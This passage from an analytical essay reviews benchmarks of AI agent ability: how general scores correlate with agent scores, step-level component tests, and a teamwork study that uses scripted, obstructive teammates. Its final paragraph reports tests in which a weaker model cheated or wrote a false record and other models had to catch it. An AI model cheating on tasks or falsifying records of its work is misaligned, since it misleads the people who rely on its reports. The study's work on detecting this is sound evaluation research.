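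The narrow range of MMLU scores could produce this result by itself. If general and agent scores correlate at 0.8 across all models, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.3 among models whose general scores are a quarter as spread out. Epoch AI may have found high correlations because it compared a much wider range of models.

The two sets of scores also came from different versions of the models. Qin and colleagues gave the general tests to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The software scores came from the versions after that training. Developers may train their models very differently at this stage, and base-model scores cannot reflect those differences.

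Their own benchmark is more informative about integration. It turns records of successful agent runs into short questions. In one type, the model sees the first part of a run and must choose the next step of the plan or write the next command. In others, it must find a bug or choose the correct fix. These are close to component tests with a clean start.

Qin and colleagues report that scores on these questions correlate closely with later agent performance. If short tests of planning and acting predict agent scores and general tests don't, then much of what the general tests miss is probably component skill. But a correlation alone doesn't show how large a shortfall remains. If every agent completed half as many tasks as its step scores predict, the correlation would still be perfect.

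### Teamwork on tasks that models can solve alone

A November 2026 study of teamwork uses a design that could be adapted to integration. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information and handling conflict. Each task has three versions:

1. The model works alone and has all the facts.
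2. It works in a team where nothing goes wrong.
3. It works in a team where a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut.

Wu and colleagues score a model only on tasks it solved alone, so that inability to do the task does not count as bad teamwork. At default settings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.8% when nothing went wrong and 76.6% when a teammate caused a problem. This drop of 20.2 percentage points was the smallest among the 18 models, and the largest was 46.6 points.

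The version without a problem is an important control, because passing a task alone does not show that a model can do it reliably. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 129 tasks alone but scored 64.6% on them in a team where nothing went wrong. Without this control, the researchers would have blamed the difficult teammate for all of the model's failures. Most studies of integration lack an equivalent control, which would be a full run in which every earlier result is correct.

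The ranking still depends on how the drop is measured. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost the most in percentage points, falling from 86.1% to 39.4%. But gpt-oss-120b, which went from 64.6% to 19.1%, lost a larger proportion of its score.

Wu and colleagues conclude that teamwork is a distinct ability, mainly because models with almost the same general capability differ by up to 11 points. The margin of error for a single score is about four points, so an 11-point difference between two particular models is hard to attribute to chance. But this is the largest difference among many pairs, and it doesn't show that the same models would do better in other kinds of teamwork.

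Their published scores also show a strong correlation between teamwork and capability. Across the 18 models, the number of tasks solved alone has a rank correlation of 0.76 with the teamwork score. However, a model that scores well on one of the eight aspects of teamwork does not necessarily score well on the others. Scores for handling conflict have a rank correlation of −0.19 with the overall teamwork score, even though they are part of it. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the second-worst model overall, had the highest conflict score.

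The tests closest to integration ask a model to take over work in which a weaker model cheated or wrote a false record. The pass rate of the leading models fell from 97% to 81% in these tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 64%, although Claude had solved more of the benchmark's tasks alone. Overall success on separate tasks evidently does not always predict how well a model checks inherited work. But these tests involve deliberate deception by another model. An agent that is good at catching such deception may still miss an honest mistake in its own earlier code, which the study did not test.
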